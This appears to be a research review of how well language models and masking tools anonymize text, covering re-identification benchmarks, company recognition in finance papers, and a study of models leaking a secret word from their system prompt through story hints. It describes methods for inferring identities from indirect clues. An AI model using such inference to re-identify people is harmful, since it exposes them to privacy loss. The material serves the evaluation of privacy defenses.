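In April, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a free model that can run on a laptop. It marks eight categories: names, addresses, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. None covers jobs, appearance, family, hobbies or events. According to its documentation, the model is trained to often leave in "context that is not strongly person-linked." "Utrecht" is the only detail in the veterinarian's passage that comes close to fitting a category.

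The filter therefore covers indirect identifiers only when they are dates or places. In its announcement, OpenAI describes the filter as "not an anonymization tool". An updated description from August, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, still lists eight categories and repeats the warning.

Even within its categories, the model relies heavily on nearby cues. In OpenAI's tests on invented sentences, it found 89% of private dates when the preceding words explained what the date was, and 22% without an explanation. It also had trouble when a text introduced a code word for an account number early on and gave the number much later.

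OpenAI reports an F1 of 0.96 for its Privacy Filter on a large set of artificial texts. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the model on 32 datasets and found an F1 of 0.46 on invented medical questions, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4o. The filter's recall on those questions was 82%, but its precision was 32%, partly because the dataset counts only details about the person asking, while the filter also marks details about other people. In financial texts, it found formatted account numbers but missed employers' names and descriptions of benefits, which can narrow down who someone is.

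Users can retrain the filter. OpenAI raised the filter's F1 on a dataset of medical and legal questions from 0.55 to 0.96 by training it on a tenth of the data. But the labels again mark names, addresses and numbers, so the gain is little evidence that the filter could learn to notice an indirect identifier such as a cello.

### The case that clinical text is already safe

Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) report much more reassuring results in *The Text Beside the Image*. They combined 13 detectors, including several language models, and replaced every span that any detector flagged. In 400 German cardiology letters, this method missed one of 2,800 mentions of a person. In a blog post of the same title, Maier (2026) concludes that with enough detectors, "pseudonymising clinical free text has become very safe".

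The result is strong evidence about names. Combining the detectors mattered. On a collection of company e-mails, requiring two of them to agree before replacing anything reduced the share of name words found from 99% to 83%. This raised the success rate of an attack that linked messages about the same person from 0.9% to 5.1%. However, the full combination also altered 13% of the harmless words in the medical letters and 38% of those in the e-mails.

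The study did not score indirect identifiers, so it is not evidence about them. The medical letters had already been de-identified, and the researchers inserted artificial identifiers to have something to find. Dates made up 85% of the inserted words, but the researchers deliberately left them in the text and excluded them from the score. The right answers did not include details such as a patient's occupation or accident. Even counting only the types of identifier that the study did replace, 9.5% of the letters still contained at least one.

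Maier and colleagues also gave a language model one masked mention and ten candidate names. When neutral placeholders replaced the names, the model picked the right person 34% of the time in the European court cases, where the detectors had found 99.6% of the name words, and 63% of the time in a well-known collection of news and other texts. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The researchers think the model remembered the original texts, which are public. Realistic false names reduced its success to 11% and 29%, apparently by misleading it, but an attacker who knows the method can turn the false names back into placeholders.

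In the medical letters, the model did no better than guessing with any of the replacements. Access to those letters is restricted, so the model had probably never seen them. An attack that tried to link letters about the same patient also failed, but it had succeeded only 2.7% of the time before replacement. Neither test included an attacker who knew the patient, such as a relative or a nurse.

### Details that matter only together

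None of these tests requires a model to identify details that are harmless alone but revealing in combination. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) does, although it tests whether private attributes can be inferred, not identities. In its leading example, a guest asks a holiday landlord for a fridge that stays cold, a juice box by the bed and a list of the carbohydrates in the food. Each request is ordinary, but together they suggest diabetes.

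The benchmark has 5,000 invented messages, each with a profile of the sender and a policy listing the attributes the sender wants to hide from the recipient. The model must find every group of two to four details that together reveal a hidden attribute, and name the attribute. It gets only partial credit for finding part of a group. The researchers chose the details first and had a language model act as an attacker to check them. Each detail alone had to bring the attacker less than 45% of the way from a blind guess to certainty, and the whole group had to bring it at least 50% of the way. A program then wrote a message around the details and added a few similar-looking details that reveal nothing.

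Large proprietary models did far better than the models people can run on their own computers, and those smaller models missed most of the groups altogether. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best among models without special training, but a model with only four billion parameters beat it after training on part of the benchmark. As with the small model in the *AgentDoxx* experiment, the test texts came from the same source as the training texts, so the skill may not carry over to real letters.

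The task is easier than an editor's in one respect, because the model receives the sender's true profile, which shows what has to be hidden. The answers are also less clear-cut than the definition suggests. For an attribute with two possible values, a single "weak" detail could make the attacker 72% sure, while the whole group of details made the attacker only 75% sure. Human reviewers and models from four other families checked the groups and accepted more than 80% of the evidence, but disputed the rest. Such groups are also hard to collect from real documents. The researchers extracted 104 candidates from 200 congressional and court documents, and only 20 passed their checks.

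Human reviewers rarely noticed the combinations of details without help, and with a detector's help, their performance was limited by the detector's. If people miss combinations this often, the human annotations in other benchmarks may also omit some, and a model that found them would get a lower precision score.

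## Do models catch identifiers that are disguised or only implied?

People rarely describe themselves in the standard phrases that software detects best. Someone who lives near San Francisco may write "cali" or mention the train to work, and a reader can infer the state from either. RAT-Bench (Krčo et al., February 2026) compares how well anonymization tools handle plain, disguised and implied mentions of the same kinds of detail.

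### People from the census, texts from a model

The researchers began with survey records that the US Census Bureau publishes without names. They used nine attributes: state, sex, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. For each text, they drew five of the nine at random and chose a person whose five values gave an attacker a better than 90% chance of identifying that person in the whole US population. The 100 people in the main test are therefore unusually easy to identify, so a tool gets no credit for protecting someone who was never at risk.

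Each person also received one invented direct identifier: a name, address, phone number, e-mail address, Social Security number or credit card number. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then wrote the details into a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting. It did so in three forms, which the benchmark's examples illustrate.

| Detail | Plain | Disguised | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
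| State | Lives "in the state of California" | Has "been in cali" as far back as memory goes | Usually takes "the BART" to work |
| Marital status | Is "divorced" | Is "not married any more" | Mentions a change in life after "Amy and I split up" |

BART is the San Francisco area's rail system. Disguised mentions also include numbers written as words and names spelled out letter by letter. The implied texts contain no direct identifiers, because it would be unrealistic for people to hint at a phone number. They are therefore harder to compare with the other two forms, where a single missed number is enough to identify someone.

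The invented texts are not always coherent. In one published example, a patient born in November 2025 talks about homework and acne. When a text only implies identifiers, an inconsistency like this could mislead the attacker about the person's age.

### One chance in five

After a tool has processed a text, GPT-4.1 acts as the attacker and guesses each detail in the original. If it gets the direct identifier right, the person counts as re-identified. Otherwise, the researchers use the Rocher model to estimate the chance that the indirect identifiers it guessed correctly lead to the right person. A chance above one in five also counts as re-identification.

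Suppose the attacker recovers a woman's date of birth and her state, which has six million residents. If birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, about 100 women there share hers. A guess has a 1% chance of being right, so she counts as protected. If the attacker also recovers her occupation, which one resident in 500 has, only 0.2 other women on average match all three details. A guess then has about a 90% chance of being right, and she counts as re-identified. A tool can therefore protect someone by removing a single well-chosen detail, such as the occupation here.

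Krčo and colleagues call the threshold lenient, since guidance from the UN's humanitarian office accepts a risk of at most 5%. Moving the threshold hardly changed the ranking of the tools they compared.

### What the tools left behind

The table shows the share of people the attacker could still identify after each tool ran. The "general instruction" is a prompt published by Anthropic that asks a model to remove all personally identifying information and gives a few examples, such as names and phone numbers. The "category list" comes from the research tool Rescriber and includes demographic attributes and education. Azure, Presidio, Scrubadub and Textwash are entity maskers.

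| Tool | Plain | Disguised | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Scrubadub | 37% | 89% | 29% |
| Textwash | 39% | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1, general instruction | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1, category list | 45% | 76% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, general instruction | 48% | 64% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general instruction | 37% | 72% | 21% |
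| Average of all 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

The attacker's average success rate after the tools had processed the texts was lowest for implied details, at 28%, but the tools also gave the least protection there. Of the people the attacker could identify from the original texts, the average tool protected 56% when the mentions were plain, 30% when they were disguised and only one in eight when they were implied. Small differences mean little, since the attacker's success rate for implied details was 33% with Gemini and 32% on the original texts.

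On these figures alone, language models did only slightly better than entity masking. The five set-ups based on language models left an average of 38% of people identifiable from plain mentions, 67% from disguised ones and 26% from implied ones, compared with 41%, 68% and 30% for the six entity maskers.

The language models' main advantage was that they damaged the text less. Azure protected people best from plain and disguised mentions, but it did so by deleting a great deal of text. In one transcript it blanked the "one" in "None", apparently because it is a number. In another, where a speaker spelled out a name letter by letter, it blanked the word "people" and left the name. GPT-4.1 with the general instruction came closest to Azure's protection and left more of the harmless text intact.

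The share of people identifiable after GPT-4.1's edits rose from 26% with plain mentions to 58% with disguised ones, although Krčo and colleagues write that language models do equally well on both. Their claim fits direct identifiers better, because language models usually recognized the disguised names and numbers that caused most of the maskers' failures. Even so, when a text contained three disguised direct identifiers and nothing else to find, GPT-4.1 left at least one recoverable in 60% of cases. If its misses were independent, it missed about one in four of these identifiers. It missed only 1% of direct identifiers when each text contained a single one in plain form.

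Smaller models also miss more identifiers in messy text. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) tested two maskers, spaCy and Presidio, and a language model with three billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B. They used 100 clean texts and 560 with typos, shorthand, missing punctuation or mixed languages. Both maskers found 73% of place names in the clean texts and 46% in the messy ones. Qwen's share fell from 94% to 47% for place names and from 100% to 54% for credit card numbers.

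Part of the drop in Qwen's score came from labeling errors that would not expose anyone. The scoring required the right label, and Qwen often labeled card numbers as Social Security numbers and sometimes treated a city as part of an address. Software that blanks everything marked would still remove those details. But Qwen's output was unusable for 14 of the messy texts, and a program relying on it would have removed nothing from them.

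Krčo and colleagues also tested three tools on 50 texts each in English, Spanish and Chinese. GPT-4.1 left between 24% and 26% of people identifiable in all three languages, and Azure left between 14% and 16%. Presidio left 48% identifiable in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, probably because the name-finding software it relies on is weaker outside English. All of the texts mentioned identifiers plainly, so the comparison does not show whether GPT-4.1 can catch an identifier given in Spanish slang or in a hint that only a reader in China would understand.

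### The same model as anonymizer and attacker

GPT-4.1 was both the attacker and one of the anonymizers, so its ability to infer an identity from a clue can be compared directly with its ability to treat that clue as a risk. People call both abilities recognition. In 19 of the 100 implied texts, GPT-4.1 identified someone from clues it had left in place when told to remove identifying information.

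In one text, GPT-4.1 left in a remark about children from "our district" visiting the Tech Museum in San Jose, which points to California. In a widow's account of her evenings, Llama blanked the words "husband" and "radio" but left in that someone had "passed away two winters ago" and that she was now alone, and the attacker still worked out her marital status.

A vague instruction is one possible explanation, since Anthropic's prompt does not mention marital status or education. To test this, Krčo and colleagues listed all 15 of the benchmark's identifier types in the prompt and ran GPT-4.1 on 50 texts. The share of people who remained identifiable fell from 30% to 14% for plain mentions and from 56% to 42% for disguised ones. The change helped much less with implied mentions, where the share fell from 18% to 16%, a difference of one text.

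The attacker may also have had an easier task. It received a specific question, such as which state the person lives in, and could search the whole text for anything relevant. An anonymizer has to check each remark for anything it might reveal, without a specific question to guide the search.

Anthropic's Clio prompt, which summarizes a conversation in at most two sentences, left only 4% of people identifiable from plain or disguised mentions. This protects people well, but it is weak evidence that the model recognized the identifiers, because a summary that short omits nearly everything.

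### Kinds of detail that nobody listed

Krčo and colleagues also tested an iterative anonymizer designed by Staab and colleagues, in which a model repeatedly attacks the text and rewrites it to defeat the attack. The anonymizer needs a list of attributes to protect, and Krčo and colleagues changed only that list.

| List given to the anonymizer | Plain | Disguised | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 kinds of identifier in the benchmark | 2% | 18% | 18% |
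| The same 15 and ten others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Five of the 15, chosen at random | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Presidio's standard list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

The anonymizer left almost nobody identifiable from plain mentions when it had the exact list, but it left 44% of people identifiable when its list covered only five of the 15 kinds of detail. Each plain text contained six target details, and such a list would include two of them on average. The anonymizer evidently removed the listed details and missed much of the rest.

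It still removed some unlisted details. A random list of five would on average leave out two thirds of the direct identifiers, so a tool that removed only listed details should have left at least about 67% of people identifiable. The lower figure suggests some recognition of unlisted details, although it may partly be a side effect of removing listed ones. For example, a model that removes names may also remove e-mail addresses that contain them.

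An incomplete list may be worse than none. With the general instruction and no list, GPT-4.1 left 26% identifiable from plain mentions. The iterative method with a partial list left 44%, though it also uses GPT-4.1 and costs far more to run. The methods differ in other ways, so the list may not explain the whole gap.

The 2% figure is probably too optimistic for real use. GPT-4.1 rewrote the texts, attacked them between rewrites and then served as the final judge, so the texts had been revised to resist the same model that judged them. The test of unlisted details is also easier than real use, because its "unlisted" details were still ordinary census categories such as race and occupation, which any model's training data will have described as personal information. The benchmark has no unusual details like the veterinarian's cello or the fire at the riding school.

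### What a better attacker might find

The attacker's limits affect the results for implied details most. All 100 people were chosen so that their five indirect identifiers would almost certainly single them out, yet GPT-4.1, the attacker, identified only 32 from the untouched implied texts. It missed the other 68 either because it failed to infer enough of the details or because the clues were too weak for anyone to infer them. A stronger attacker might identify many of these people, and a tool that had left those clues in place would then score much worse.

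Krčo and colleagues tried later GPT models as attackers, but GPT-5 often refused to guess personal attributes. They maintain a public leaderboard for anonymization tools, but adding newer anonymizers will not solve this problem unless the attacker improves too.

One of their measures, the share of implied details that a tool makes unrecoverable, depends less on the attacker's strength. Of the details that GPT-4.1 could infer from the original texts, most tools made fewer than 10% unrecoverable for most attributes. A stronger attacker would infer more details, probably subtler ones that the tools are even less likely to remove. GPT-4.1 could still reduce the share of identifiable people from 32% to 19%, because losing a single detail can bring someone below the one-in-five threshold.

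Changing the attacker may have less effect on which tools look best. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) had three families of models guess people's sex, occupation or relationships from edited texts. Switching families changed the outcome of 124 of 504 comparisons between edited versions. In 119 of these, a statistically detectable difference appeared or disappeared, and in the other five, the ranking of the two versions reversed. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini, were older than today's strongest attackers, so the result offers only limited reassurance.

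Duong and colleagues also found a weakness in scores that, like RAT-Bench's, count only correct guesses. They built an editor that replaced words revealing a patient's sex with their opposites, such as "he" for "she". The editor misled the attacker about most patients and got the best privacy score. But the edited text still revealed the sex to anyone who knew about the swap. When they told the attacker about it, the average probability it gave to the true sex rose from 25% to 77%. Most of the tools in RAT-Bench blank out details rather than replace them with false ones, so this weakness probably had little effect on its results.

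### Malaysian towns and festivals

Some implied details require local knowledge to recognize. Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, rebuilt the benchmark for Malaysia, using an artificial population of 400,000 modeled on census records from 2000. The texts, in Malaysian English and Malay, may imply a person's state by mentioning a town such as Ipoh, ethnicity through festivals such as Hari Raya or Deepavali, and marriage through giving angpao, the red envelopes of money that married adults hand out at Chinese New Year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the texts and also tried to infer the personal details from them, and it was told to make its inferences from a Malaysian context.

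At first, the attacker identified only 5% of people from the implied English texts. Many of the texts did not contain enough evidence, so the researchers strengthened the clues in 61 of the 100 by hand, and the rate rose to 35%. A low score for implied details can therefore result from weak clues in the test rather than from good protection or a weak attacker.

The table shows the results in Malaysian English, using the same two prompts as the American test.

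| Tool | Plain | Disguised | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91% | 35% |
| Presidio | 40% | 50% | 2% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 18% | 59% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, general instruction | 21% | 24% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, category list | 21% | 31% | 1% |

On the Malaysian texts, Haiku did nearly as well on disguised mentions as on plain ones. GPT-4.1, given the same general instruction in the American test, left 58% of people identifiable from disguised mentions. Haiku is newer and may be better at this, but the Malaysian disguises were probably easier to see through, since Presidio also did better on them, leaving 50% identifiable instead of 77%.

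Haiku's low figures for implied details do not show that newer models are better at recognizing implied identifiers. Presidio's figure was also low, at 2%, and Presidio does not reason about what a festival implies. Many of the Malaysian clues were probably names of towns, holidays or institutions, which a masker can blank without recognizing that they reveal anything about a person.

OpenAI's filter did best on plain mentions even though it covers few categories, because removing a date of birth is often enough to bring someone below the threshold. Its result on disguised mentions was more than three times as high, which fits its reliance on familiar formats and nearby cues.

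In Malay, Haiku left between 23% and 29% of people identifiable, averaged over plain and disguised mentions. Presidio left 40% identifiable, even though it kept much less of the original wording, scoring 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for Haiku. In one example, Presidio deleted large parts of a harmless conversation but left in the speaker's pension fund number.

Neither benchmark has a usable result for implied details in a language other than English. The researchers did not correct the implied texts in Malay by hand, and the attacker identified only 7% of people before any tool had processed the texts, which leaves too few cases to compare the tools. The Spanish and Chinese texts in the original benchmark contained only plain mentions.

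## Does recognition extend to companies and other entities that are not persons?

Nearly all the tests described so far concern people. The best evidence on companies comes from finance researchers, who hide company names when testing whether language models can forecast. A model that recognizes the company may draw on training data about what later happened to it instead of forecasting.

### Why finance researchers hide company names

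In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) illustrate look-ahead bias with a 2019 headline announcing that Google will report its third-quarter earnings the next day. Suppose a researcher asks a model how this headline should affect Google's share price. The news is neutral, but a model trained on later data may classify it as bad because the earnings turned out to be poor. Glasserman and Lin distinguish this bias from a distraction effect, in which the model's general associations with Google affect how it interprets the headline.

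Telling a model to disregard later events does not reliably prevent this. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in particular quarters. In one version of the test, it answered correctly for 98% of the quarters after 2010, compared with 40% of those after its real knowledge cutoff.

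Glasserman and Lin replaced the company's name in news headlines with "Blahblahblah" and asked GPT-3.5 whether the news was good or bad for the stock. They noted that this is not always enough, because most models would connect the release of a new iPhone with Apple, much as readers connect the blue pill with Pfizer. So they also looked up each company's products and services in a Google database and replaced up to 20 of them.

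Their published examples show that such a list can miss indirect identifiers. In a headline about a delayed video game, the program replaced "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but left the game's title, *Halo Infinite*, which on its own points to Microsoft. In another, it replaced "AMD" but left "Xilinx", the name of a company in merger talks with AMD.

In the years covered by GPT-3.5's training data, simulated trades based on the masked headlines earned more than trades based on the originals. Knowledge of future returns should only help, so Glasserman and Lin concluded that the model's general knowledge of the companies had hurt the trades more than it helped. The effect was particularly strong for larger companies, about which the model presumably knew more. But trading returns are only indirect evidence of recognition, because they do not measure how often GPT-3.5 worked out which company a masked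 headline was about.

### Recognizing a company from its business

*Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (Greve and Sablica, 2025) directly measures how well language models recognize companies from earnings calls, in which managers present a company's results to investors. The calls came from 35 companies, including IBM, Netflix and Microsoft. Greve and Sablica removed company names, executives' names and web addresses, and split the calls into passages. Given a single passage and no list of candidates, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the right company 93% of the time and GPT-4o 89%.

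These figures overstate recognition for an average passage. In each run, the researchers tested only the roughly 4% of passages whose organizations and products they could swap with those of another company. Some of these passages contained details that nearly gave the company away, such as Call of Duty in a passage from the game publisher Activision Blizzard. The calls also dated from early 2018, well before either model's knowledge cutoff, so the training data may have included the transcripts.

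A call by the chipmaker AMD is a better example of indirect identifiers. Its opening mentions a "Financial Analyst Day" on May 6 in New York. None of these details is unusual for a large company, but Greve and Sablica say the combination allowed many models to recognize AMD. The same passage also gives the dates of two bank conferences at which an AMD executive would speak, and Greve and Sablica do not report removing the details one at a time, so another combination might have been enough.

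As a remedy, the researchers exchanged organizations and products between similar passages from different companies, which reduced the models' accuracy to 60% and 56%. In one successful exchange, both models attributed a passage from Cadence, which makes chip design software, to its competitor Synopsys, and the Synopsys passage to Cadence. In a failed exchange, the program changed IBM's "Global Business Services" to "Global Business King", after an Activision subsidiary, but left the abbreviation GBS in place. Both models still named IBM.

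Some researchers still mask only the most obvious details. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026), a study of stock analysts' reports, hides the company's name, its ticker symbol and the analyst's target price, but keeps other financial forecasts and the analyst's explanations. An explanation of why a company's sales should grow is likely to describe its products and markets.

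### Entity neutering

Engelberg and colleagues introduced a more thorough method, entity neutering, in 2025. It keeps changing a text until a second model no longer recognizes the company. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), who applied it to earnings calls in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, describe the steps:

1. A language model replaces names and other identifying terms with placeholders.
2. A recognizer, which is a separate run of a language model, tries to name the company and date the call. If it gets neither right, the text is finished.
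3. Otherwise, the first model paraphrases the text to remove recognizable expressions. For example, it may change "SEC", the US stock market regulator, to "the regulatory body".
4. The recognizer tries again. If it succeeds, a new round begins with stricter masking instructions. After three rounds, the procedure keeps the last version even if the recognizer can still identify it.

Engelberg and colleagues tested neutering on more than 500,000 financial news articles. After neutering, ChatGPT and other models identified the company no more often than chance. When the models could not identify the company, the sentiment extracted from the neutered text agreed with that of the original more than 90% of the time and predicted stock returns about as well.

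Wu and colleagues compared neutering with ordinary entity masking on earnings calls. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, could still name the company in 66.9% of the calls after masking, but in only 9.0% after neutering. The 9.0% figure may be too low, because GPT-4o-mini was also the recognizer used during neutering.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues found much higher recognition rates with the larger GPT-4o. They neutered chief executives' opening statements from calls held between 2006 and 2023. GPT-4o named the company in 66% of the statements from large companies, 41% from medium-sized ones and 31% from small ones. It recognized every statement by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The use of a stronger model probably explains part of the difference from Wu and colleagues' results. But all these calls took place before GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff, so it may also have memorized the transcripts,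 whereas most of Wu and colleagues' analysis uses calls held after their model's cutoff.

One neutered statement came from the furniture company Ethan Allen, and GPT-4o correctly identified the company, quarter and year. Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe the text as generic business language, but it mentions wholesale backlogs, a retail division, "design centers" (Ethan Allen's term for its showrooms), a large order that a customer had delayed, and earnings helped by a change in tax law. The tax change fits early 2018, just after a major US tax cut. Neutering had removed the names and numbers but left these ordinary facts, which are informative in combination.

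Companies are harder to recognize from short texts. When GPT-4o received a month's worth of neutered headlines about one company, it correctly named 56% of the companies in the largest tenth by market value. With one headline at a time, the share fell to 7.5%. Random guessing among those companies would score 1.4%, but always naming the company with the most headlines would score 7.0%, so GPT-4o recognized very little from single headlines. The effect of text length helps reconcile GPT-4o's success on earnings calls with Engelberg and colleagues' result, since a news article contains far fewer clues than a call thousands of words long.

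Memory of the texts does not fully explain GPT-4o's success. It named the company in 29% of 133 headlines from a one-month period after its knowledge cutoff, compared with 21% of headlines from before the cutoff. The later sample is small and may contain more large companies, but GPT-4o could not have seen those headlines in training, so it must have relied on what it knew about the companies.

Neutering can succeed even if no model can pick out the details that identify a company. When the recognizer identifies the company, the next round masks the whole text more strictly, regardless of which clue revealed it. The method therefore relies on both a model's ability to identify companies and trial and error.

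A recognizer's failure to identify an entity is also only limited evidence that the text is safe. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that each test covers only some of the ways a model could use what it learned in training. A model that cannot name a masked bank in a text from 2007 may still infer that the text describes a bank shortly before the financial crisis, and use that inference in its forecast.

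### What disappears with the name

Hiding a company's identity can also remove information that a model needs to understand the text. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company laying off 10,000 employees, which is a bad sign for a struggling retailer but may be a sign of discipline at a profitable technology company. If the name and the number are removed, a model can't distinguish the two announcements.

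To measure the loss, they had GPT-4o-mini read earnings calls and estimate the chance that S&P would downgrade the company's credit rating within a year. They used 2,488 calls from after the model's knowledge cutoff, so its training data could not have included the outcomes. With the original text, a one-standard-deviation increase in the model's estimate was associated with a 6.1-point higher probability of a downgrade. This fell to 4.7 points after entity masking and 4.9 after neutering. When the researchers used estimates from both the original and the anonymized text to predict downgrades, the anonymized text's estimate added no detectable information.

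They then tested for look-ahead bias in calls from before the cutoff. If the model had memorized which companies S&P later downgraded, its estimates should have been more accurate for those calls, but they were not. For this task, hiding the company had a drawback and little apparent benefit.

To find the cause of the loss, the researchers asked the model to rate ten credit risk factors for each call and quote a passage to support each rating. About 40% of the loss arose because the model lost a piece of evidence or cited a different passage once the company was hidden. The other 60% arose because it cited the same passage but rated the risk differently, usually higher. Keeping only the numbers and dates, or only the names of people and organizations, raised the 4.7 points to 5.8. The details most useful for judging a company are therefore also among those most likely to identify it.

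These results are compatible with the 90% agreement that Engelberg and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues also found that estimates from original and anonymized texts had a correlation of 0.91, and that the loss was small when the model judged the sentiment of news headlines. A company's identity often matters less for judging whether news is good or bad than for judging credit risk.

Researchers disagree about what the remaining difference means. Engelberg and colleagues treat the difference between original and neutered text as an upper limit on look-ahead bias. Wu and colleagues found a difference even where the model had no outcomes to remember, so at least part of the difference must come from lost information. The upper limit can still hold in that case, but treating the whole difference as bias will overestimate the bias. The limit could fail if the name also distracts the model,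 as Glasserman and Lin suspected, because removing a distraction improves the forecast and can offset part of the loss from removing the bias.

The same ambiguity affects *Transformer-based CoVaR* (2026), which uses news to estimate how much one bank's distress would endanger the financial system. Masking the names of eight banks and other identifying details changed the estimates by roughly 12% to 14%, but not the overall conclusion. The change could reflect less bias, less information or both.

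Other forecasts do show signs of look-ahead bias. *Discussion*, a set of 2026 conference slides about the paper *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, summarizes a test that measured how likely a model was to have seen the relevant material in training. When this measure was one standard deviation higher, the link between the model's reading of stock news and later returns was about 32% stronger. For forecasts of companies' investment spending based on earnings calls, the link was about 12% stronger. Neither effect was statistically significant after the knowledge cutoff. Whether hiding the company does more harm than good therefore depends on the forecast.

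### Confidential clients and secret projects

No published study appears to have tested recognition on confidential business documents such as consultants' memos, merger files or product plans. The finance studies come closest, but how well their results apply to such a document depends on what it is meant to conceal.

A client is probably easy to recognize if it is a large listed company, partly because there are few such companies. Singling out one of 3,000 companies takes 11.6 bits of information, compared with 19.9 for one of a million adults. Suppose a memo mentions that the client makes animal vaccines, which one in 500 listed companies does, and is based in a state that is home to one in 20. If the two facts are independent, an average of 0.3 other companies fit both, and a guess has an 86% chance of being right. An editor might well leave both facts in because they seem harmless.

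The finance studies are a poor guide to whether a model would recognize a small private company. GPT-4o recognized small listed companies less than half as often as large ones, and even small listed companies publish regular reports. A private firm may have only a website and a few mentions in the local press. A search agent could find those, but the models in these studies apparently worked without web search, so their failures are weak evidence that a private firm would go unrecognized. The models also dated from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably know more about obscure companies.

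A model cannot recall an unreleased product or secret project, because nobody has made it public, but it can still identify the company behind the document and then infer what the project is. If a memo replaces an experimental drug's name with a code name but gives the disease and the countries where trials are under way, a public trial registry may lead to the developer. The finance tests cover only identifying the company, and inferring the project remains untested.

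Suppliers, competitors and former employees may need even less information. They might recognize a project from an order for an unusual component or a delivery date, just as the veterinarian's neighbors recognize her from the fire. The recognizers in the finance studies had no such private knowledge.

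## Can a model guarding a secret notice its own hints?

An assistant that works for a confidential client knows who the client is, and it wrote any hints in its answers itself. The veterinarian's assistant, for example, might mention the night of the fire while drafting a newsletter item about rural practices. It could catch that hint by rereading the draft. But it might also answer several individually harmless questions over a month, and the answers together might fit only her. To catch that, the assistant has to keep track of what it has already said, and perhaps of what the reader has learned elsewhere.

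### A secret word and a short story

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested hints within a single text. They put a secret word such as "violin" in a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally do not see. They told the model not to mention or hint at the word, then asked for a story of five to eight paragraphs. The 15 secret words included objects, abstract ideas such as "patience", and bland words such as "invoice".

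A fresh copy of the same model then read the stories without knowing which secret word went with which story. In one test, it saw two stories with different secrets and chose the one that matched a given word, so random guessing would be right half the time. In the other, it saw one story and had up to 20 guesses at the secret word.

None of the stories contained its secret word. The table shows how often the reader still chose the right story, and in how many of 30 trials it named the word. "Hide actively" means the writer's prompt also included an instruction to avoid any themes, imagery or word choices associated with the secret.

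| Model | Right story, "do not reveal" | Right story, "hide actively" | Word named, "do not reveal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 |

Some of the hints were crude. Sonnet's story for "violin" described an elegant stringed instrument and a bow, and the reader needed one guess. Opus's story for "cactus" was set in a sun-scorched landscape with a greenhouse full of succulents, though the reader needed nine guesses to get it.

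Choosing the right story 79% of the time is strong evidence that the secret leaves a trace, but each choice provides only about a quarter of a bit, far less than it takes to single out a person. Naming the word is much harder. If 10,000 nouns were equally likely, 20 random guesses would include the right word in about one trial out of 500, whereas Opus succeeded in 14 of 30. Holtzman and West report only one false positive, so luck explains little of this.

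Leakage depended heavily on the kind of text. Short jokes leaked nothing, partly because models tended to repeat the same joke whatever the secret was. Opus told one about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. Five-paragraph essays leaked only with Llama, although they were almost as long as the stories. In a story, the model makes many free choices about setting, characters and images, and the secret can influence each one. An assistant is therefore probably less likely to leak a secret when confirming an appointment than when writing promotional copy.

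Larger models leaked more. Llama models with three and eight billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, but the reader was right 84% of the time with the 70-billion version. Google's Gemma models showed a similar jump between four and 12 billion. Holtzman and West suggest this is because larger models pay closer attention to their instructions and write more varied texts. If the small models also read their own stories, as in the main test, they may instead have left hints they were not capable enough to recognize.

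### Writing away from the secret

Telling the writer to actively hide its secret word replaced one kind of hint with another. In six of the seven models, the writer steered so far from the word that the reader chose the wrong story well over half the time. With "patience" as its secret, Opus wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives off at more than ninety. An attacker who knows that the writer is avoiding its secret can reverse the reader's choices, which would raise the reader's accuracy with GPT-5.4 from 8.8% to 91.2%. When Holtzman and West instead told the reader to look for conspicuous absences, it did better than chance only with Opus (59.5%) and Grok (69.8%).

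The stricter instruction did work against readers who had no word in mind. Across the seven models, these readers named the secret in 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stricter one. The stricter instruction therefore protects better against someone with no guess than against someone who already suspects the answer and wants to confirm it.

The writer may be unable to notice this kind of hint. Under the stricter instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, even for secrets such as "copper", but it set the story whose secret was "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room. Nothing about a waiting room suggests a lighthouse, so a careful check of that story would find no problem. Only someone with several of the stories could notice that the lighthouse was missing.

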